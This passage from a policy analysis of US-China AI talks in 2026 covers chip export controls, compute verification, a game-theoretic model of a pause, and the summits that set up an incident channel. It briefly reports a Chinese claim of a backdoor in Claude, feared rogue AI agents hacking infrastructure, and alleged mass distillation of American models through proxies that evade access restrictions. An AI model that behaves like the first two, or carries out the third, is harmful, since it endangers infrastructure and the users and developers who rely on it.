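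*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street, recalls that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships for about a decade. Japan withdrew in 1934, leaving the other signatories with fleets designed around limits that Japan no longer observed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street expects AI to be even harder to limit, because it has no equivalent of a battleship's tonnage that outsiders could measure. These examples concern the conduct of Japan and the Soviet Union, not China, so they are evidence about binding limits between rivals in general. R Street welcomes talks and objects only to signing anything enforceable.

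James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, replied in November 2026 that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking its systems and water authorities "any more than we do" (Robles and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). A government will usually keep a promise that serves its own interests. McGuire agrees that both countries want to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, but thinks Beijing worries more about falling behind. Walkinshaw's reply is therefore convincing only for promises that wouldn't slow China down much.

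How much China's reliability matters depends on what the United States stakes on it. Suppose an agreement is worth *G* to the United States if China complies, and costs it *L* if China cheats while the United States holds back. If the chance that China complies is *p*, the agreement is worth making when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or in other words when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). The numbers here are invented:

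| Agreement | *G* | *L* | Chance of compliance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning each other of AI incidents | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Delaying powerful models, with no checks | 20 | 60 | 75% |
| The same delay, with checks that catch cheating early | 20 | 10 | 33% |

Someone who put the chance of Chinese compliance at 20% should still accept the first agreement but reject the other two. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University made a similar point to Lim and Kok about the incident channel. He thinks it requires the two sides to recognise shared vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first. A channel that nobody answers would do little harm unless officials had come to rely on it.

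### Rights, and agreement among democracies

Including China could also make the rules worse. Before the Bletchley summit, the Project Syndicate commentary predicted that delegates would keep quiet about governments watching their own citizens. In the longer term, a global text written with China might leave out or soften any protection that conflicts with Party control, and Chinese officials could then cite other countries' signatures as approval.

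Kimmel thinks the two sides will never agree on censorship and wants Washington to respond by spreading American AI abroad. Leaving censorship out of an agreement on pathogens does little harm, because the agreement doesn't need to mention political speech. Leaving it out of a broad statement of principles could do more harm. If a democracy endorsed AI that is "secure and controllable", as Xi put it in July 2026, it could be endorsing political control as well as safety.

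How much censorship users of Chinese models encounter may depend on the language they use. The US government's CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese, at rates close to those of the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. If other Chinese models are similar, most foreign users will see little censorship, though Chinese speakers in Taiwan and Singapore will see more.

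If an agreement stayed silent on surveillance to keep China in, Uyghurs and Chinese dissidents would lose out and have no say in the deal. Excluding China would not free anyone there from surveillance, however. It would not guarantee strong rules either, because the US government has its own reasons to dislike some of them. The Pentagon, for example, refused to accept Anthropic's limits on surveillance of Americans. How much the loss to Uyghurs and dissidents should count against a lower risk of catastrophe is a value judgement that evidence cannot settle.

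Japan objected in 2023 that like-minded countries should agree among themselves first. The results at Bletchley partly support this, since the smaller group on the second day backed a statement on testing that China did not. But Britain got both that statement and a text that included China in two days, so a meeting with China need not replace one without it. Countries meeting without China may not agree as equals either. According to The Star's *Bessent to CNBC* (2026), Bessent said that the United States would use "US best practices, US values" to decide the way forward and "then roll those out to the world". Other democracies might want a larger say. The best remaining reason for separate meetings is that allies can discuss weaknesses in their own defences, or in Chinese models, more frankly than they could with Chinese officials present.

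### Concessions on chips and Taiwan

Some members of Congress worry more about what President Trump might give up to get a result from the AI talks than about the talks themselves. In September 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, urged him in a letter to keep American AI and chipmaking technology away from China and to reject Chinese objections to arms sales "out of hand". Trump had already called a package of arms for Taiwan, worth up to $14 billion, a "negotiating chip", according to The Straits Times' *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026). He wasn't speaking about AI, but if he is willing to trade arms sales for something, he could trade them for an AI agreement.

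The record so far is mixed. During the May summit, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip. Bessent said he knew nothing about it and that the Commerce Department made such decisions (Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The timing looks suspicious, but Beijing limited imports of the same chip, so the clearance would have been an odd thing for China to demand in return.

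In November, with another round of AI talks due that month, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar praised the rule for closing a loophole. The rule suggests that the talks had not won China relief from export controls, though Washington could still trade it away later.

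McGuire would protect against such trades by keeping export controls out of the AI dialogue, and Kimmel would leave the controls to the economic talks where the two governments already discuss them. That separation is hard to maintain because Bessent runs the American side of both, and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, is in charge of economic policy. China can also demand concessions in exchange for continuing the talks. It suspended climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The more the United States values an AI dialogue, the more it would lose if China suspended it.

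### The same fears in Beijing

Chinese officials have reason to ask how including the United States could harm them. The most commonly reported fear is that safety rules would freeze the American lead. Kimmel thinks Beijing may see proposals to pause training as a covert way to contain China, and cites a Chinese state media article that accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Americans have given grounds for this suspicion, although The Economist describes some of it as paranoia. McGuire recommends "maximum pressure" to widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, after which China would be more willing to accept limits and would have little leverage in negotiating them. In the essay where he called for a slowdown, Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the US and the world".

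Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, asked the United States not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI and proposed that the two countries install "guardrails and brakes" together (ChinaTechNews.com's *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026)). But China presumably means brakes that would still let it catch up, since it has objected to any that wouldn't.

Beijing also fears that Americans would use the talks to gather intelligence, and some former American officials recommend the talks for that reason. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, said in July 2026 that dialogue is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going", including its failures. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploiting them (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China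 AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a good argument to make to a sceptical Congress, but it would reinforce Beijing's fear if Chinese security officials read it.

Chinese companies were already being careful. That same month, a commission that advises the US Congress made its first such trip to China in seven years and could not get meetings with several leading technology companies, according to Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*. The suspicion extends to products. According to Tsinghua CISS, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

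The two governments could address part of this fear by sharing their methods for testing models but not the results, as Knight and Singer propose. Chu argues for talks without distinguishing between methods and results.

### Bessent's argument from the lead

In May 2026 Bessent told CNBC (2026) that the United States could talk to China about AI because "we are in the lead", which is a reason to think it could take the risk. Lawder reported that Bessent also thought the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all.

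McGuire goes further and argues that a larger American lead would produce a better agreement, because China would fear American AI enough to accept limits and would expect the United States to catch it cheating. Kimmel expects the reverse. China is building up its nuclear forces towards parity and declining to negotiate while it is behind, and Kimmel thinks it will do the same with AI. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the side that is behind also has more reason to cut corners.

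Cold War history partly supports both views. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, when the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. They did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the two forces were roughly equal. Rivals may therefore reach modest agreements while one is ahead, but the one behind may refuse limits on its main weapons until it has caught up. McGuire attributes the 1963 agreements mostly to the Cuban Missile Crisis, and China and the United States have had no such scare over AI.

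The size of the American lead is unclear. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models in April 2026 (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute declared that China had caught up. Kimi K3 trailed only the two latest American models in a general ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*). But UK AISI and CAISI found it well behind at cyberattacks, and a CAISI chart shows Chinese models trailing in that field since early 2025 (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The gap may therefore be weeks in ordinary work but months in the abilities that matter most for security.

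If China closes the gap with the United States, American experts would have less to leak, and dangerous Chinese models would be a bigger threat to Americans, so cooperation would be worth more to the United States. Yet by Bessent's reasoning, Washington would then be less willing to talk. Beijing might be more willing, since an agreement would no longer mean accepting second place. An agreement that either country would keep only while the United States led could collapse within months. Bessent's argument is therefore a better reason to set up channels now than to expect American terms to last.

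### Where each cost begins

The objections become serious at different degrees of inclusion.

| Objection | Where the cost begins | Where it is greatest |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Technical exchanges, even informal ones | Foreign inspection of laboratories and data centres |
| Bad faith | Signed promises that others rely on | Binding limits that nobody can check |
| Legitimacy | A place in the room | Signatures on a broad, vague text |
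| Bargaining | Any talks that one side wants more than the other | Binding limits, where the most is at stake |
| Weaker agreement among democracies | Shared meetings | A single forum that replaces all others |

Only the objections about legitimacy, bargaining and frankness among allies count against including Chinese officials in talks at all, and holding separate meetings on narrow subjects reduces all three concerns. Even McGuire and R Street, who doubt that China would keep an agreement, support such meetings. The fourth premise is fairly secure for talks of this kind, although people who put great weight on denying Beijing respectability may still reject it.

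Binding limits are a harder case because inspectors could reduce the risk of cheating by China or the United States but would also increase the risk of leakage.

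## What stands in the way of cooperation

Even if the American and Chinese governments both decided that a binding limit on their most powerful models was worth the risk of leaks, they might still fail to get one. The US Senate might reject the treaty, a dispute over chips might break off the talks, or there might be no known way to check that the other side was complying. Barriers like these stop governments that want to cooperate, whereas drawbacks such as the risk of leaks give governments a reason not to want to. The fifth premise is that the two countries can overcome the barriers.

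American export controls on chips are an obstacle that Chinese officials who would like an agreement can't remove. Washington could relax the controls at any time but would see that as a sacrifice.

### The chip controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. It has tightened them irregularly, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to chip sales worldwide and to the weights of some models. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

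In December 2025 Trump loosened export controls on one chip, Nvidia's H200, but not on the company's newer Blackwell chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But when Trump and Xi met in May 2026, reportedly no H200s had reached China, because Beijing was restricting purchases (CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*). In July Kessler told Congress that "very few" had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

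Beijing then allowed some imports. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought it wanted to ease a shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under case-by-case import licences. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In its third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's product family. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

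The day before, BIS had released a rule on rented computing power. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips they could not buy, using data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 H200 chips. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to get a licence.

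Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

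The Chinese foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against understandings between the two countries (*US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026)). The commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

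### A safeguard or a source of distrust

American officials present the rule as a safeguard to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). If it makes sense to keep the best chips from a rival's laboratories, the same reasoning applies to letting those laboratories rent them. The rule's exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies supports this reading, since there would be no need to exempt them if the aim were to hurt Chinese business in general.

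Chinese officials see the controls as an attempt to keep China behind. They have some grounds for this, because apart from that exemption the rule's threshold depends on how much computing power a data centre supplies, not on what Chinese customers do with it. A company that runs software for hospitals can need as many chips as one that trains a frontier model. Because Chinese companies are not allowed to rent these chips in Singapore, their government could easily see a proposed limit on training runs as a continuation of the same policy.

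Both readings can be true, since a measure that one country adopts for its own safety can look hostile to the other. It is harder to say whether the chip controls are the main source of distrust. The Chinese side reportedly refused to discuss safety at Geneva in 2024 until Washington lifted them. But in May 2026 the American trade representative said that the leaders had not discussed the controls, and Beijing announced an AI dialogue anyway. Three days after BIS released the November rule, Xi was still urging the two countries to coordinate on AI risks. The controls have not stopped the two sides from talking. They are a bigger obstacle to a binding limit, which China would have to accept while the United States kept most of the world's computing power.

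Opponents of the export controls, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that they speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, and Beijing's limits on the H200 suggest that China wanted to use its own chips regardless of the controls. A shift to Chinese chips would also make verification harder, because American officials can trace Nvidia's chips through the company's sales records but have no such records for Huawei's.

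### Accusations of copying and hacking

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of distillation. It alleges that since late 2024 they have extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used proxy services called "transfer stations" to get around the American companies' regional restrictions. The agencies think the Chinese government was "likely" aware.

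China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The US agencies agree that distillation can be legitimate but object to the scale, the deception and the breaches of the terms of use. The number of tokens indicates how hard the companies tried, not how much they gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

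The dispute also hinders safety work. A Chinese researcher who sends an American model thousands of questions to test its safeguards looks much like an engineer collecting answers to train a competitor. An American company that wants to stop the engineer will probably block the researcher too. The two governments could fix this fairly quickly by agreeing on a list of approved researchers whose accounts the companies would leave open.

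The United States and China have been shutting out each other's AI products. In October 2026 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and China's commerce ministry objected (China Economic Net, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Alibaba has banned its staff from using Claude. Contacts between the two countries' scientists seem to have held up better, at least in open research, but published papers contain little information about whether either country's experts can examine the other's closed models.

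Hacking is an older grievance and will probably last longer. According to CSIS, strong evidence has emerged since 2023 that Chinese state hackers have broken into American energy, water and communications networks, apparently to prepare for a possible conflict. Trump said after the May summit that Xi had raised American cyberattacks on China, and added, "what they do, we do too". Neither government is likely to stop spying, so an agreement on AI will have to work between countries that hack each other. The United States and the Soviet Union also spied on each other while they negotiated arms control.

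### Taiwan and politics at home

Taiwan was among the long-standing disputes still hanging over the presidents' meeting in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). AI negotiators can't settle it, and a crisis over the island could end their talks overnight. Taiwan's factories also make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so anyone who wanted to count chips at the source would need records from there. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and might object to any arrangement that gave Taiwan's government an official role.

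Much of the pressure in Washington is for tougher export controls. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to bring rented computing power under export law. Senators have proposed bills that would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, have the Commerce Department track chips, and push the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on Chinese chipmakers (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)). If Congress put the controls into law, a president could no longer trade them away without Congress.

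The administration is divided too. Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said, "I understand both sides of it". BIS then took the unusual step of announcing that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. So the Treasury, which leads the AI talks with China, also helped write the restriction China was protesting.

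Politics in Beijing is less visible, but the handling of the H200 suggests a similar division. Chinese AI companies wanted foreign chips, while officials responsible for self-sufficiency had reason to keep them out. The compromise allowed in a small number of chips under individual licences.

Much of the recent goodwill depends on the two presidents personally. Xi went to the airport to meet Trump in November, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him that "as long as you and I are in charge" there would never be a problem (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But Trump's term ends in January 2029. A treaty would bind his successor more firmly than a personal understanding, but it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The trade truce between the two countries expires sooner, on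 10 January 2027.

### Global rules or a deal between two countries

The two governments also disagree about what form an agreement should take. At the November meeting of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China wants the United Nations to be the main channel. Xi's 2023 initiative supported talks within the UN framework on setting up an international institution to govern AI.

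While it lasts, this disagreement rules out a universal treaty that includes the United States, but it is less of an obstacle to an agreement between the United States and China. Trump objected to rules for the whole world, and Xi asked in Shenzhen for coordination between the two countries. The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, though it mentioned no specific safety mechanism.

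In that account, however, Trump wanted to cooperate on "super intelligence". People in Washington now use the phrase for all AI, but EconoTimes took Trump's "SI" to mean superintelligence, and a Chinese official might easily do the same. Negotiators already struggle with *anquan*, and now they also have to define an English term.

Trump's opposition to restrictions may be a bigger obstacle than the choice of forum. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". A president who doesn't want limits at home is unlikely to accept them internationally, whether through the UN or in a private deal with Xi.

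### What inspectors could check

Even two willing governments would need a way to verify a binding limit. Most proposals rely on monitoring computing power, because chips and buildings are easier to inspect than ideas. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes the AI Futures Project's plan for a pause, in which each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited data centres.

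Inspectors could begin by checking how many chips a country has. They would compare its declaration with what factories had made and sold, then visit data centres to see whether the chips were there. Smuggling complicates this. Epoch AI estimates that roughly a third of the computing power in China comes from smuggled chips. If so, an honest Chinese declaration would have to include many chips that China was never supposed to have, and its government may not know where they all are.

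The Megaspeed case shows how slow such checks can be even when the authorities cooperate. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and visited Megaspeed's sites with Singaporean police a month later. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. An inspection that slow would confirm a breach of a pause too late.

Large data centres are hard to hide, because the biggest use as much electricity as a city and their construction shows up in satellite images. But those images don't show what the chips inside are doing. A cheat could also spread the work over many small sites, which is presumably why the American rule counts linked data centres as one.

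Inspectors could check training runs by comparing the calculations a data centre's chips did with the work the developer declared. Suppose 10,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, run at 40% of that speed for 90 days. They do about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations in total. If the declared work adds up to only 2 × 10²⁵, a third is missing, and the inspectors can ask what the chips were doing. They could also ask for copies of the model saved at intervals during training, and repeat a short stretch of the training to see whether one copy leads to the next. Inspectors could confirm the developer's description this way without repeating the whole run.

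Verifying limits on AI is still much harder than counting missiles. An inspector who finds an undeclared missile has found a violation, but the same chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. Developers also keep finding ways to get better models from the same chips, whereas missiles don't become more powerful while they sit in their silos. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even a strict cap on the computing power used for training would not stop AI from advancing, because data and algorithms would keep improving. A cap that was safe when it was set might therefore be too high a few years later.

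### How long a pause would stay checkable

*Agreements Have a Clock* presents a mathematical model of this problem. In it, a leading country and a follower both stop making their AI models more capable for 36 months but keep acquiring chips. Their computing power doubles every six months, but because of diminishing returns, their capacity for research doubles only once a year.

The follower is six months behind at the start. If it cheats while the leader stands still, its progress each month is:

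own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second part represents knowledge that spreads from the leader, and at first it accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. It shrinks as the gap closes, so a cheating follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. But a follower that waits before cheating will have more computing power when it starts, so it would need only 8.6 months to catch up after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. The gap between the two countries' models looks the same throughout, but the longer the follower waits, the less time the leader would have to discover the cheating and respond.

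In the model, monitoring deters cheating once the chance of timely discovery, *q*, reaches about 32%. Keeping the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, undetected cheating 3.2, and an open race 1. If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries are back in a race. Cheating is therefore worth 1 × *q* + 3.2 × (1 − *q*), which is no more than 2.5 at or above that threshold.

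Suppose inspectors would discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the leader has *w* months to respond. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *mw* is about 0.383, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from a pause over a race, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The window must be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length after 18.9 months, after which the two countries can no longer sustain the pause voluntarily.

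The date changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |
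| The follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

These dates are not forecasts, because the values of racing and cooperating are invented. The model also leaves out false alarms, and it counts the money and effort that monitoring takes but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. A 32% chance of discovery may be enough to deter cheating in theory, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, and it would be hard to persuade a defence ministry to accept that risk.

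The leader's threat to restart the race must also be believable. A race is only moderately dangerous in the main example, but it carries an 80% chance of catastrophe in the scenario behind the model. At that level of danger, the leader would at first rather let the other side cheat than start racing again. The pause then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race less deadly and before the follower's catch-up time gets too short.

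The catch-up time keeps falling because computing power keeps growing. It would stop falling if the two countries also froze their stocks of chips, but that would be a much larger sacrifice, particularly for China, which needs more computing power to put AI agents in most of its factories and offices. China could more easily give up some frontier development, but a pause that didn't limit chips would be harder to keep.

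Export controls and defences against distillation make Beijing less willing to sign a pause, but they could also make one easier to police by slowing the follower. In the model, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the spread of knowledge from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. As the gap narrows, Beijing may become more willing to sign, but each side would have less time to catch the other cheating.

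### How an agreement would end

Both governments would also want to know how they could leave an agreement. Finke surveyed eight treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none includes criteria for judging whether it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a country can leave. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. North Korea used one in 2003 to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though many other members don't recognise its withdrawal.

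An agreement on AI needs conditions for relaxing its limits, because almost everyone expects to relax them one day. But the conditions that are easiest to check are the least informative about safety. Anyone can see when five years have passed, for example, but AI may be no safer by then. A condition such as "researchers have learned to control these systems" would be much more relevant to safety, but the two governments could argue endlessly about whether it had been met. They could also use a count of AI accidents, but a country that wanted to keep the limits could cause accidents to raise the count.

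Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members can't agree on the conditions in time, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised research first and left binding cuts until later. Because AI moves much faster, Finke would impose the limits at once and postpone only the conditions for lifting them.

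A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so members should have time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts to build one.

These terms fit badly with the model of a pause. Five years is more than three times the 18.9 months for which the pause holds in the main example. The notice period is also a problem if a country that discovers cheating has to wait four months before it can lawfully restart. A two-month delay reduces the limit to 10.9 months, and with a four-month delay the pause would hold for only about the first four months. The comparison is rough because Finke is considering a cap on computing power among the NATO countries and China, not a complete pause by two countries. It still suggests that an agreement should let members respond to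 proven cheating much faster than they can withdraw for other reasons.

### Who could remove the barriers

The barriers differ greatly in who could remove them and how soon. The times here are rough judgements.

| Barrier | Who could remove it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| American controls on chips and rented computing | The president, or Congress if it puts them into law | Weeks, or years once they are law |
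| Chinese limits on foreign chips | The Chinese government | Weeks |
| Safety researchers' lack of access to foreign models | Companies, with their governments' consent | Months |
| Disagreement over global rules | The American and Chinese leaders, who can avoid it by dealing with each other directly | At once for a deal between two countries |
| Opposition in the Senate to a treaty | American voters and senators | One or more elections |
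| Lack of tested methods of verification | Engineers and inspectors, with access to real data centres | Years |
| Distillation and hacking | Both governments, but only in part | Years, if ever |
| Taiwan | Nobody in the AI talks | No foreseeable date |

The two governments could warn each other of accidents or compare how they test models without first removing any of these barriers. The fifth premise is true for that kind of cooperation, though a crisis could interrupt it, but it is not yet true for binding limits on frontier models. Trump and Xi could settle the dispute over chip controls at a single meeting, and their governments would still have no reliable way to tell whether a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia was training a forbidden model.

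## Talks between the American and Chinese governments

The American and Chinese governments have tried only the easier kinds of cooperation. Between November 2023 and November 2026 they agreed on two dialogues, a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, and one sentence about nuclear weapons. Bessent says the two presidents have also reached an understanding about military decisions.

### The talks under Biden

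Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Their officials took six months to arrange the first meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes that meeting as more like "setting up the table" than an attempt to produce results. Both governments published accounts of the meeting, but neither reported a concrete agreement.

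By American accounts, the Chinese diplomats mainly wanted to discuss chip controls. They could reasonably regard the controls as an AI issue, but the American technical experts could not lift them. The two governments later agreed to a second round of talks, but Biden left office before it happened.

The leaders themselves agreed on the sentence about human control of nuclear weapons, at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments included it in their accounts. The commitment is narrow because an AI system could still interpret radar data, warn of incoming missiles or rank targets, so the person making the decision might depend heavily on a machine. The governments also didn't say how either could check what the other was doing.

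Official talks then stopped. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026), Xiao called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without any.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi restarted the process in Beijing in May 2026. A few days after Trump's visit, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent thought meetings could begin within four to eight weeks. But in July, Quartz (2026) reported that the governments had not yet settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. China wanted technical rather than political talks this time, and expected to spend a month deciding which ministries to send.

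The first meeting took place in September as part of the trade talks. Xinhua reported it on 21 September (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). Three days later, China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, which were in their eighth round (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The ministry's statement included no specific result on AI and otherwise covered matters such as tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment.

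Holding the AI talks alongside the trade talks has advantages, because the trade negotiators meet regularly and answer to people close to both presidents, whereas the Geneva delegations had no second meeting. But a quarrel over tariffs could now also stop the AI talks, and trade officials know little about testing models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds that in both countries the people who know most about evaluating models are often not the ones who can make policy.

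Xi's state visit to the United States began on 23 September. On the second day, Trump wrote that China shared his wish to leave AI as it was (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Yet Xi urged safeguards at the White House the same day, according to The Business Times. At the end of the visit, the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel. The Chinese foreign ministry also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

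The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The official Chinese account does not mention minimum guardrails. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against the security risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) mainly contrasted the two men's approaches.

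### Two texts for one agreement

In September, each government published its own account of what it had agreed to. The table uses the wording in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both accounts.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
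| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The texts are similar enough to show that officials negotiated them together. The dates differ only slightly, but American officials could say they had kept to their version if the next exchange took place in October or if the presidents talked about AI in Shenzhen.

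The difference in names may matter more. For now the two governments have agreed to report incidents involving the technology, but they call it by different names. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government kept writing "AI", and its account of the Shenzhen meeting uses "super intelligence" only when reporting what Trump said. If China had accepted the American term, its officials would probably have used it.

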